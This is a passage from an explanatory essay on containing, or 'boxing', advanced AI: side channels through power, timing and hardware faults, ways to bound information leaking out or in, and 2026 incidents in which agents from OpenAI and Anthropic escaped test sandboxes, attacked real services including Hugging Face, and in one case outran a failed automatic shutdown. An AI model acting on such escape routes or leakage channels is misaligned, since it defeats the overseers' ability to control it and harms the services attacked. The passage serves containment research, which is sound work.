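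Power cables need filters, which block rapid changes but have to let the mains current through. Commercial filters usually leave a range of several thousand hertz (cycles per second) open. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most that such a channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B the width of the open range in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. If 10,000 hertz are open and the signal is as strong as the noise, the cable can carry up to 10,000 × log₂ 2, or 10,000 bits per second.

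Defenders can reduce the channel's capacity, C, by adding noise. Once the noise is much stronger than the signal, ten times as much noise cuts C to about a tenth, but no amount of noise brings it to zero. MIRI calculates that limiting a channel a billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires noise more than a million times as strong as the signal. Reaching that ratio becomes practical if an enclosure has already greatly weakened the signal.

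MIRI estimates that the parts needed to protect a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, less than 0.5% of the racks' price of roughly $32 million. The estimate comes from three weeks of research. It leaves out guards and the most thorough inspections, which could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time.

It also assumes that defenders can tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, stealing a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But the same rate carries about 600 letters of plain text per second, enough to send a novel in about 15 minutes. A limit that protects a model's weights may therefore not stop an AI from sending messages.

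MIRI was considering a government that hides transmitters in its own data centre to deceive foreign inspectors. Developers who want to seal their own AI have an easier task, because they have no reason to install hidden transmitters.

### Constant power and masking

Keeping the power draw constant removes the differences between computations instead of hiding them in noise. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes circuits that switch the same number of bits in every operation, whatever the data. These circuits are larger and slower than ordinary ones. Operators could also smooth a whole machine's power draw by running useless work whenever the real work slackens, but they would pay for peak power all the time.

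Another defence, masking, lets the power vary but makes it unrelated to the secret. To process a secret bit s, a chip picks a random bit r and works separately on r and on s ⊕ r, which is 1 if s and r differ and 0 if they match. Each piece is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so measuring only one of them reveals nothing about s. An observer who measures both can combine them, so designers may split the secret into more pieces. *Double Strike* (2026) describes the resulting overhead as quadratic, so doubling the number of pieces roughly quadruples it.

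Some AI chips may not need masking to protect individual weights. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) considers hardware that multiplies the same input by many weights at once. In theory, with more than about 15 multiplications at a time, the total power draw no longer reveals any single weight. Running multiplications in parallel doesn't hide coarser facts, such as when the machine is running.

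### Counting what can escape

Suppose a sealed AI runs for up to 1,000 hours on a machine that draws the same power whatever it does. Outsiders can see only when the machine stops, and the operators keep it busy until the next full hour after the AI finishes. There are then 1,000 possible observations, so an outsider learns at most

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits,

however much the AI has computed. The outsider learns less if some finishing times are more likely than others.

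An observer who can distinguish at most N outcomes learns at most log₂ N bits. The logarithm grows slowly, so even a crude restriction leaves only a small leak. If the operators rounded the finishing time to the second, the 3.6 million possible times would carry only about 22 bits. To remove the last 10 bits, the operators would have to run the machine for the full 1,000 hours every time, even if the AI finished on the first day.

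Most of the protection in this example comes from keeping the power constant. If outsiders could tell high power from low in each second, up to 3.6 million bits could leak over the same 1,000 hours. That is 450 kilobytes, the length of a short novel.

This bound holds however intelligent the AI is, because it depends only on how many outcomes outsiders can distinguish. It fails if outsiders can see something the operators overlooked. It also covers only a single run, and each new run can release another ten bits.

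In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to a large data centre that serves customers. They call stopping every bit "likely futile" and instead estimate how much would still leak. In their design, all traffic passes through a gateway that overwrites the parts of each message that a sender could choose freely, holds the message briefly, and releases it on a fixed schedule.

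The timing of hardware failures could still leak information. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. If someone faked these failures and chose where in an answer of up to 8,000 tokens each one struck, each could carry about 13 bits (log₂ 8,000), for a total of about 1,000 bits a day. Inspectors could reduce this leak by causing some fake failures themselves.

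### Messages hidden in permitted answers

The gateway does not change the answers, which could carry hidden messages. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes limiting such messages by checking how well a declared computation predicts the answers. The method is meant for international agreements in which inspectors want to know whether a data centre is secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

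*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a scheme in which all traffic passes through the inspectors' equipment, which records a digital fingerprint of the traffic without revealing its contents. The inspectors later choose an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation, run on the recorded inputs, predicts it well. If the computation predicts the output exactly, the output could not have carried a hidden message.

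One can measure the room in bits. If the declared computation gives the actual output a probability q, the unexplained information is

−log₂ q.

An output that is certain to appear has 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, at most 1,024 outputs can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more. A cheater who must stay within 10 bits can therefore choose among at most 1,024 messages.

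Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which would make them hard to predict. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. Repeating the computation with the same seed then gives nearly the same words, though small differences in how hardware rounds numbers can change some of them. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information that a cheater could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum. At one assumed level of traffic, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

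Each token from that model could carry at most about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is roughly 0.1 bit. A 1,000-token answer could therefore leak only about 100 bits. But Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs generating text at full speed would leak about 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Limiting the total amount of text also helps, and Rinberg and colleagues note that Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason.

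The method can catch someone who tampers with the server, but it doesn't limit what an untampered AI can output. Rinberg and colleagues say it offers no defence against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. If a boxed AI hides a message in its output, repeating the computation will produce the same message, so the unexplained information will be zero.

Checking also takes a lot of computation if neither side may see the other's secrets. One option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the data, that somebody carried out a computation correctly. According to Rinberg and colleagues, producing such a proof for a model the size of Llama 2, released in 2023, takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. The 2026 proposal also describes two options that need less computation, in which one side repeats the computation inside an enclosure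 that the other controls.

### Keeping programs apart

Many side channels let one program learn about another on the same chip. Developers can remove these leaks by giving an AI its own hardware, although some of that hardware will then sit idle. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI systems from the most capable attackers, prohibits external network connections and requires tests of whether information can get out.

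Programs that share a machine depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to keep them apart. Most kernels are too large for anyone to prove they do this correctly. An exception is seL4, which has only about 10,000 lines of code. In 2013 its developers published a machine-checked proof that it enforces a form of noninterference, the condition Goguen and Meseguer defined for a perfect seal. With a suitable configuration, one program cannot use memory or other storage to affect what another sees.

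The proof assumes that the hardware works as its model describes. It covers the channels that Lipner thought designers could close with few resources, but not timing channels, which Lipner thought would take too many.

Trusted hardware protects a program even from the kernel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how this works for AI models. The processor isolates and encrypts part of its memory so nothing else on the machine can read it. It also signs a statement identifying the code it is running, which lets a remote user check that nobody has replaced the program. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have similar protection.

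Encrypted memory can stop outsiders, and even a company's own staff, from reading a model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of dangerous models might want to keep the weights inaccessible to themselves from the start of training. But encrypted memory doesn't stop the program inside from sending messages. The hardware also disables the tools programmers normally use to watch a program run, which is a disadvantage for anyone who isolated the AI to study it.

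Side channels also remain. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SNPeek* that the makers of confidential virtual machines, a common form of this technology, do not promise to prevent them. Developers have to do that themselves, and the available fixes either work only in particular cases or are too slow. Cankaya adds that rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's chip suppliers, and that someone will still have to guard the machines against physical tampering.

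### Computing on encrypted data

Trusted hardware has to decrypt data before computing on them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this step. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry aims to let a worker process data without being able to see them. For example, a computer could take an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3 and produce an encrypted 5, without learning any of the three numbers. A *fully* homomorphic scheme supports both addition and multiplication, and any computation can be built from these.

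Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposed using such a scheme to contain a hostile AI and have it design a friendly successor before it can affect anything outside. The computer runs the AI in encrypted form, along with an encrypted program that tests any successor the AI designs. If a design passes, the program deletes the hostile AI and lets the successor send a single message. The plan needs an automatic test for friendliness, and Christiano wrote that he was supposing "optimistically" that researchers would have one.

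Encrypted computation would also close many side channels. The computer carries out the same sequence of operations whatever the hidden data are, and the encrypted values look random to anyone without the key. So if the encryption is secure, even a complete record of the computer's power use should reveal only the scale of the computation. The weak points are the key and the decrypted message. Whoever holds the key can read everything, and a message from a design that wrongly passed the test could be as dangerous as one from the original AI.

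The main obstacle is the extra computation required. The discussion of the 2010 proposal included a hope that an AI might one day run ten times as slowly on twenty times as many processors, using 200 times the computation in total. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption was not yet usable at the scale and speed AI models require.

The security of these schemes also depends on unproved assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* aims to avoid such assumptions, but the schemes it considers work only on quantum computers.

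### A box against every known channel

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an AI agent they call "unambitious". A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent, and opening the door ends the session. The agent is designed to maximize only the rewards it receives before then, so it should gain nothing by seeking power in the outside world. The argument requires that no information leave the room while the door is closed.

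Cohen later sketched a room that might meet this requirement. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a vacuum, a layer of concrete, a second vacuum, and more concrete, all inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If anything breaks through the glass or concrete, the pressure in one of the vacuums rises and triggers explosives that destroy the computer.

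Cohen assumed that information can travel only through moving matter, light (including radio waves) and gravitational waves. The vacuums and the cage block almost all of the first two. The operator and the computer have only limited energy to make a signal, so noise outside the room could drown out whatever gets through.

A critic objected that there might be a channel nobody knows about. People can prove an escape impossible only under some theory of physics, and a superintelligent AI may understand physics better than they do. Cohen replied that people can still judge how likely such a channel is, and thought it very unlikely that a computer with a fixed energy supply could use one.

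Cohen's reply is reasonable for new physics, because physicists have tested the behaviour of ordinary matter at these energies very thoroughly. A more realistic danger is an effect that physicists understand but the designers overlook. For example, Hertzbleed, in which a processor's power use affected its speed and therefore its timing, surprised chip makers.

The room would also be hard to cool. Cohen suggested putting ice on the floor. A server with eight modern GPUs gives off about 10 kilowatts of heat, which would melt roughly 100 kilograms of ice an hour. A large AI could therefore run in the room only briefly.

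### Does a computer have to give off heat?

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must give off at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure turns two possible states of the memory, 0 and 1, into one. This reduces the memory's entropy, so by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

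Today's chips are far from this limit. Based on measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, one 16-bit operation on an A100 uses hundreds of millions of times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle give off arbitrarily little heat. Such a *reversible* computer uses only steps that it can undo. For example, it can replace two bits a and b with a and a ⊕ b, because repeating the step restores b. It can't replace them with a single bit that is 1 only when both are 1, because a 0 could have come from three different pairs.

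In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation reversibly. The machine keeps a record of its steps, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards until the record is gone. This takes more time and memory, and the machine would have to run slowly to give off very little heat. It would also leave fewer traces, because at the end the memory would hold only the input and the answer.

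Ordinary computers give off heat, but the heat need not reveal what they are computing. Landauer's minimum for erasing n bits is n × kT ln 2, whatever the bits contained. In real chips, power use also varies with the data, but this comes from the circuit design, so designers can reduce it without violating any physical law.

The heat of a whole machine also combines the effects of everything it does, so the same total could come from many different computations, as with a power meter's reading.

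### The argument from computability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. Their argument has nothing to do with heat or radio waves. It uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. From there, the argument takes five steps:

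1. Suppose that a program called Harm could always tell, in a finite time, whether any given program would harm people when run on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, without affecting anything outside, and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, it never reaches the harmful step.
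4. Harm could therefore reveal whether T stops, simply by judging the new program.
5. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but its bearing on containment depends on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it wouldn't. Such a strategy has to distinguish harmful from harmless behaviour perfectly, whereas a sealed box doesn't have to distinguish them because it blocks both.

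The second step even assumes isolation, since T must be unable to harm anyone while it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that complete isolation, for example in a metal cage that blocks radio waves, would mean giving up the benefits of a superintelligent AI. They do not argue that it is physically impossible.

The theorem also rules out only a single method that works for every program, so particular programs can still have definite answers. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very simple theoretical machines. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of the machines with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every case with a machine-checked proof, although the general problem remains unsolvable. Operators can also avoid the halting problem by setting a time limit. If they switch off every program after 1,000 hours, they don't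 need to know whether it would have run forever.

The result matters more for people who want to let out some of an AI's actions or answers. No filter can always block the harmful ones and always pass the rest, and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate. A filter can still avoid letting anything harmful through if it passes only what it can prove harmless, but it would then block many harmless answers too. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this kind of proof would be workable for a superintelligent AI, because people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and its input would then be the state of the whole world.

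## Can the AI be kept from learning about the outside?

Most of the defences described so far stop information from leaving the box. Chalmers thinks a sealed world must also stop information from coming in, because an AI that understands its observers may find a way to influence them. One of his maxims for developers is "Minimize input", which means not talking to the AI or letting it read anything people have written.

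Chalmers points out that even an AI given no texts could draw conclusions about the people who designed its world from how they designed it. He therefore wants designers to remove as many quirks as they can, along with any hint that the world was designed. He jokes that the AIs might start an "unintelligent design" movement to search their world for flaws that reveal its creators' weaknesses. An AI that found no flaws could still act on the mere possibility that designers exist. Chalmers concludes that nobody could confine an AI far beyond human level this way.

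His last step is the weakest. An AI that knew nothing about its designers would have to behave in a way that led almost any designer to release it. The argument is much stronger if the AI knows something about them, so it matters how much a sealed program can find out.

### What a program can learn from inside

In *Side-channels*, a short post from December 2022, a researcher who writes as davidad argues that it is far easier to stop information from getting into a program than to stop it from getting out. An observer outside the computer can learn about the computation from any of its physical effects, including the power draw and radio emissions described earlier. The program has no instruments of its own. If it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same result, every computer that runs it correctly gets that result. A program that adds 2 and 3 gets 5 in a hot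 room or a cold one, so it can't learn the temperature from its result.

The argument can be written in the notation used earlier. Let W be any fact about the outside, D the program together with everything people feed into it, and R a complete record of what happens inside. D completely determines R, so

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; D).

The AI can't know more about W than the program and its inputs contain. If they contain nothing about viruses, the AI can't learn anything about real viruses, however intelligent it is. Davidad thinks it could learn at most that its operators have a certain amount of computing power. It couldn't be sure even of that, because they might be using shortcuts it doesn't know about.

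davidad sets two conditions. The sandbox must have error-correcting memory and no clock, network access, randomness or other source of unpredictable results. The training inputs must also be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms obeyed different laws. davidad doesn't think AI developers meet either condition by default, and urges them to adopt at least one.

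D includes the program itself, so Chalmers's point about design still applies. It also includes every change the researchers make after watching the AI. If they try 1,024 versions of the program and continue with the one they like best, their choice can put up to ten bits of information about their preferences into the box.

### Quirks, faults and hidden clocks

Readers of the post raised several objections, all of which concern whether real computers behave like mathematical functions.

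One objection was that an AI could learn about its hardware from arithmetic. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of an addition can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. If a machine splits a long sum among eight processor cores, the rounding errors can therefore reveal the split. davidad replied that binary numbers of roughly this kind are a natural choice, which alien engineers would probably make too. Some details are less universal. For example, davidad expected at least 10% of alien computers to have a special way of storing numbers very close to zero. If the figure were exactly 10%, seeing this feature would give the AI log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about its makers. The critic answered that every such detail adds a few bits. davidad would filter out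 the details that vary between manufacturers, but the AI would still learn something about the machine from the rest.

Another objection was that cosmic rays and other disturbances can flip bits in memory, and error correction reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. davidad cited a US government study of large computing clusters that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 1 to 3 million device-hours, so the expected number of faults in the whole run is between 0.0002 and 0.06. davidad concluded that an AI would probably get zero bits of information this way.

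Those figures are too reassuring for today's systems. The 100 MW, 90-day computation considered earlier would take roughly 127 million GPU-hours if each GPU and its share of the other equipment draws 1.7 kilowatts. At the same fault rates, the expected number of faults would be between 0.03 and 2.5. The true number could be much higher, because studies of memory faults often count each memory chip as a device, and a GPU contains dozens of them.

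Errors can also arise outside memory. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that faults in a GPU's unprotected circuits can produce wrong results with no error signal, and that even rare events matter in large clusters. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that such faults can recur under particular conditions of temperature, workload or power supply. A pattern of errors could therefore carry a little information about the room, but an AI could use it only if the errors had a lasting effect. In fault-injection experiments, *TrainSDC* (2026) found that the effects of some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

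So the channel isn't perfectly closed, but davidad's other reply still holds. The errors are close to random. A flipped bit might reflect the temperature of a chip, but no program can make the errors carry facts about life on Earth, such as the structure of a virus.

The most serious objection was that the sandbox might contain a hidden clock. Spectre, a family of processor flaws, lets a sandboxed program, such as the code in a web page, read data from outside its sandbox. davidad answered that these attacks need a clock or some other unpredictable input, which the sandbox would not provide. A critic replied that any overlooked source of unpredictable behaviour might serve as a crude clock and make all these attacks possible again. The critic also found davidad's argument circular, because it assumes developers have removed everything unpredictable and then concludes that nothing can get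 in.

The mathematical argument is sound, but it applies only while the machine computes the intended function. This is why facts about the hardware matter. An AI could learn nothing about people from them, but they might help it find a bug serious enough to break the seal.

davidad points out that full determinism has precedents. Programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, must give exactly the same result on every machine or the computers could not agree. Large AI systems are harder because thousands of chips work at once, and some must wait for others if the order of operations is to stay fixed. davidad thinks developers could manage this with no noticeable loss of speed. Ordinary AI software does not yet reach that standard, as the small mismatches in Rinberg and colleagues' repeated computations showed.

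### How much does an AI need to know?

If some information will always get in, developers could try to keep the amount too small to be dangerous. The research group Convergence Analysis proposed this in 2023 under the name *input boxing*. Suppose an AI has I_T bits of information about its surroundings at time T:

I_T = information at the start + information gathered − information used up.

If an outcome X, such as escape, requires I_X bits of information, the AI cannot achieve X while I_T < I_X. The proposal assumes that the AI draws every possible conclusion from the information it has, so greater intelligence would not help it.

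The idea comes from a theorem about control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared a controller that can measure a system with one that acts blindly. They measured success by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy, the uncertainty about its state. With S for the state of the system and A for the controller's action, their limit is

ΔH_sighted ≤ ΔH_blind + I(S; A).

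ΔH_blind is the most a blind controller could achieve. Each bit of information about the system therefore adds at most one bit of control.

Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the light cannot reduce the uncertainty, because the light is still equally likely to be on or off whatever it does. If it can see the light, it can make sure the light ends up off, which removes one bit of uncertainty using one bit of information. In a chaotic system where any uncertainty doubles at every step, a controller that can only nudge the system must keep gathering at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

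The theorem gives input boxing less support than it seems to. If the light has a button that turns it off whatever its state, the controller needs no information. In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd compare this blind control to a hand brake, which works without measuring anything. An AI with access to a powerful enough button could do great harm blindly. The theorem also measures control by how much it reduces uncertainty, so an explosion that makes the state of a building more uncertain doesn't count as control. And the limit applies only to a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states. An AI that acts repeatedly can learn from each result.

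John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether a similar limit holds for a broader measure of control, the number of bits an agent can choose in the outcome. He conjectured that observing N more bits allows at most N more bits of control, and then accepted a counterexample. In it, a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender first gives a random 50-bit password. A sender who has seen the password can send all million bits, while one who has to guess it succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and so sends only about a billionth of a bit on average. Observing 50 bits therefore adds nearly a million bits of control. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, whose theorem is about a different quantity.

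Convergence Analysis replied that a password is useful only because it lets the agent gather or unlock more information, which input boxing would also restrict. That is true of a password to a library, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's example, in which the sender learns nothing after the password and composes the million bits itself, according to its own goals. An AI that already had a harmful message or program to send would need only the fifty bits.

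A better reply is that the sender must also know that the lock exists, how to use it and what lies behind it. This knowledge counts towards I_X, so the sender needs more than fifty bits. But a simple rule takes few bits to describe, so the total could still be tiny compared with the effect.

The definition of input boxing still holds in the counterexample, since an AI without the password is locked out. But the definition's "cannot" is too strong. An AI that knows 40 of the 50 bits has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the rest, and it will eventually succeed if it can keep trying. In practice, nobody knows I_X for a real escape. Fifty bits is about the information in eleven random letters, so a limit on total information would have to be extremely strict to exclude every secret that short. Developers would do better to consider which facts get in. Convergence Analysis also suggests this, as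 a more practical version that gives up the guarantee.

### What can an AI infer from very little?

Keeping particular facts from an AI works only if it can't deduce them from what it does see. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that a strong enough reasoner could deduce a great deal. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that people read as a string of bits, and the best minds work on decoding it. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half. The bits form a picture, and further pictures over several decades let physicists work out the laws of the universe it shows. People eventually realise that they live in a simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent. They learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access and take over their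 world. This takes half a billion years for humanity but only three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky wanted to show that a limit on inference can exist and still be too loose to help. Each new bit can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. But the first picture alone has over four million bits, about as many as the plain text of a novel, and a perfect reasoner could in principle use them to pick out one possibility from 2 to the power of four million. He also claims that by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis.

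A computational physicist disputed this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. Two apples dropped side by side appear to fall straight down, not towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory to an observer who doesn't know about the Earth. More video frames would help less and less, since the two-thousandth shows almost nothing that the first twenty did not. The post's own pictures of an apple and of grass were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's theory nor general relativity.

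Some readers defended the weaker claim that a superintelligence would think of relativity, since its equations are short. That may be right, but thinking of a theory is different from knowing it is true. If an AI listed every simple theory of physics, the list would include the correct one, but the AI would have no reason to rely on that theory over the others.

The two sides disagree less about sealing than about what the AI is shown. Yudkowsky states that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and davidad proposes giving the AI only inputs that are uncorrelated with the outside world. *That Alien Message* is a good argument against showing an AI a few harmless-looking photographs, because photographs depend on physics, cameras and the people who took them, but a much weaker one against showing it only board game positions.

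### Self-play and human text

davidad's best example of a careful input is Go, the board game. A system such as AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learns by playing against itself and sees no human games. It gets the rules, a board and the result of each game. These would be the same in any universe where somebody had chosen to play Go, so even a vastly more capable system of this kind would learn nothing about human psychology or biochemistry. It would also be useful only for playing Go.

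A language model is at the other extreme. Its developers train it on text equivalent to millions of novels, much of it from the web. davidad gives Common Crawl, a large public collection, as an example of data that nobody has chosen with this kind of care. Such text covers how people think, what persuades them, how computers work and how their security fails. It probably also includes proposals for boxing AI. By the end of training, the model's weights contain much of this, so inward sealing is mostly lost before the model first runs, and cutting the network cable afterwards does not remove what it has learned.

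An air gap can still keep a trained language model from learning recent or local facts, such as today's news, who its operators are, or the password to a particular machine. These facts can matter a great deal, as Wentworth's example shows. But each question the operators ask may reveal some of them.

### Restricting the training data

Many training sets are possible between Go and the web. davidad suggests a simulator of simple mechanics, filled with randomly shaped objects. An AI trained on it might help with some engineering, but it would also learn roughly how solid objects behave in the real world. The list of posts on *AI Boxing (Containment)* includes a 2022 proposal to raise AI in a simulated world, or "simbox", and a 2024 proposal to train advanced AIs only on texts in Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia.

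| Training material | What it could reveal about the outside | What the AI might be good for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play at Go | The rules of one game | Playing Go |
| Formal mathematics | Which definitions and problems interest people | Proofs that a computer can check |
| Simulated solid objects | Everyday mechanics | Some engineering |
| Sumerian texts | An ancient society and a good deal of human psychology | Ancient history, perhaps general reasoning |
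| Web text | Most of what people have written down | Most of what language models do now |

Sumerian texts contain nothing about modern computing or biology, but people wrote them, so they fail Chalmers's test. A simulated world could leave out human writing entirely, but Chalmers notes that simulating a whole physical world in detail would take enormous computing power. A world with simple physics, where the AIs' minds run as separate programs, would need less. But its inhabitants would find no brains inside their heads, and Chalmers thinks they would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate. They would be right about their world, and this would give them a clue to how it was built.

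Removing selected topics from ordinary text would preserve more of the AI's usefulness, but the remaining text may be correlated with what was removed. A model trained on a lot of chemistry and medicine but no virology could work out some virology, and it is hard to estimate how much.

Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, proved this for a simple mathematical model. An environment has n possible states, and an agent can take any of m actions in each. At first every way the environment might respond is equally likely. The agent's policy, a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, earns the most reward possible in the actual environment. They showed that this policy then contains exactly

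n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. The reason is that there are mⁿ possible policies and, by symmetry, each is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ. With 1,000 states and four actions, the policy contains 2,000 bits.

The result applies only to perfect performance in environments the agent can fully observe. It holds however the information got in, so a designer who wrote the policy by hand would have supplied the same 2,000 bits. But an agent whose policy contained no information about its environment could do no better on average than one that picked a policy at random. An AI that acts well in the real world must therefore contain information about it, and inward sealing can keep out only what the AI's task doesn't require.

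This standard limits an AI's usefulness least in mathematics, because a theorem that is true in this universe is also true in the octopuses' universe. An AI trained only on formal mathematics could know almost nothing about people and still produce proofs that a computer can check, though the Claude model behind the Riemann proof was not such a system. The standard limits usefulness most in medicine, because an AI choosing between two cancer treatments must know some human biochemistry, which is one of the subjects davidad most wants to keep out.

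## How far do AI developers isolate their models, and at what cost?

Around 2010, many people assumed that developers would isolate an advanced AI. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares recall sceptics telling them that nobody would be foolish enough to do otherwise, and that only highly trained gatekeepers would ever talk to it.

Companies connected the models they released to the web, let them run code and offered them to anyone who would pay, because an assistant is worth more if it can search the web and read a customer's email. Yudkowsky and Soares add that competition discourages restraint, since a company that tightly constrained its AI would fall behind a more reckless one. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reports that OpenAI believed models must be accessible online to be useful, for research as well as for services like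 ChatGPT.

When companies isolated their systems, they often did so to prevent theft. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI kept proprietary technology on offline computers, controlled entry to some offices with fingerprint scans and adopted a "deny-by-default" internet policy. These measures keep outsiders from learning about the AI, but they don't limit what it can do while it runs. Developers used sandboxes for that purpose, mainly when testing unreleased models, but in 2026 several of these sandboxes turned out to be open.

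### The incidents of 2026

In July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down. The agents had also broken into other services. Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026) counts four services including Hugging Face, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts five. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

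Sandboxes that had seemed adequate failed partly because the models changed. OpenAI says that its earlier models stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user. A newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. A sandbox could therefore have a flaw for a long time without any model finding it, so its good record was weak evidence that it would contain a more persistent model.

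On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The cause, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was a misconfiguration in another company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal when testers want to measure what a model can do. (In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so no seal had failed.)

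The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was able to get online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic eventually counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In another, a model attacked a real company's website in four runs. None of the models got online by deciding to break out, as The Next Web stresses, but in its September assessment Anthropic also faulted them for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

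OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, a month after it announced stronger sandboxes. An agent doing an information-search task was not supposed to have internet access but found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the July one, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), but still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

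### What the companies changed

After the July incident, OpenAI halted all research runs of its most capable models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case which could resume (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Under its new network rules, breaking into one program or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

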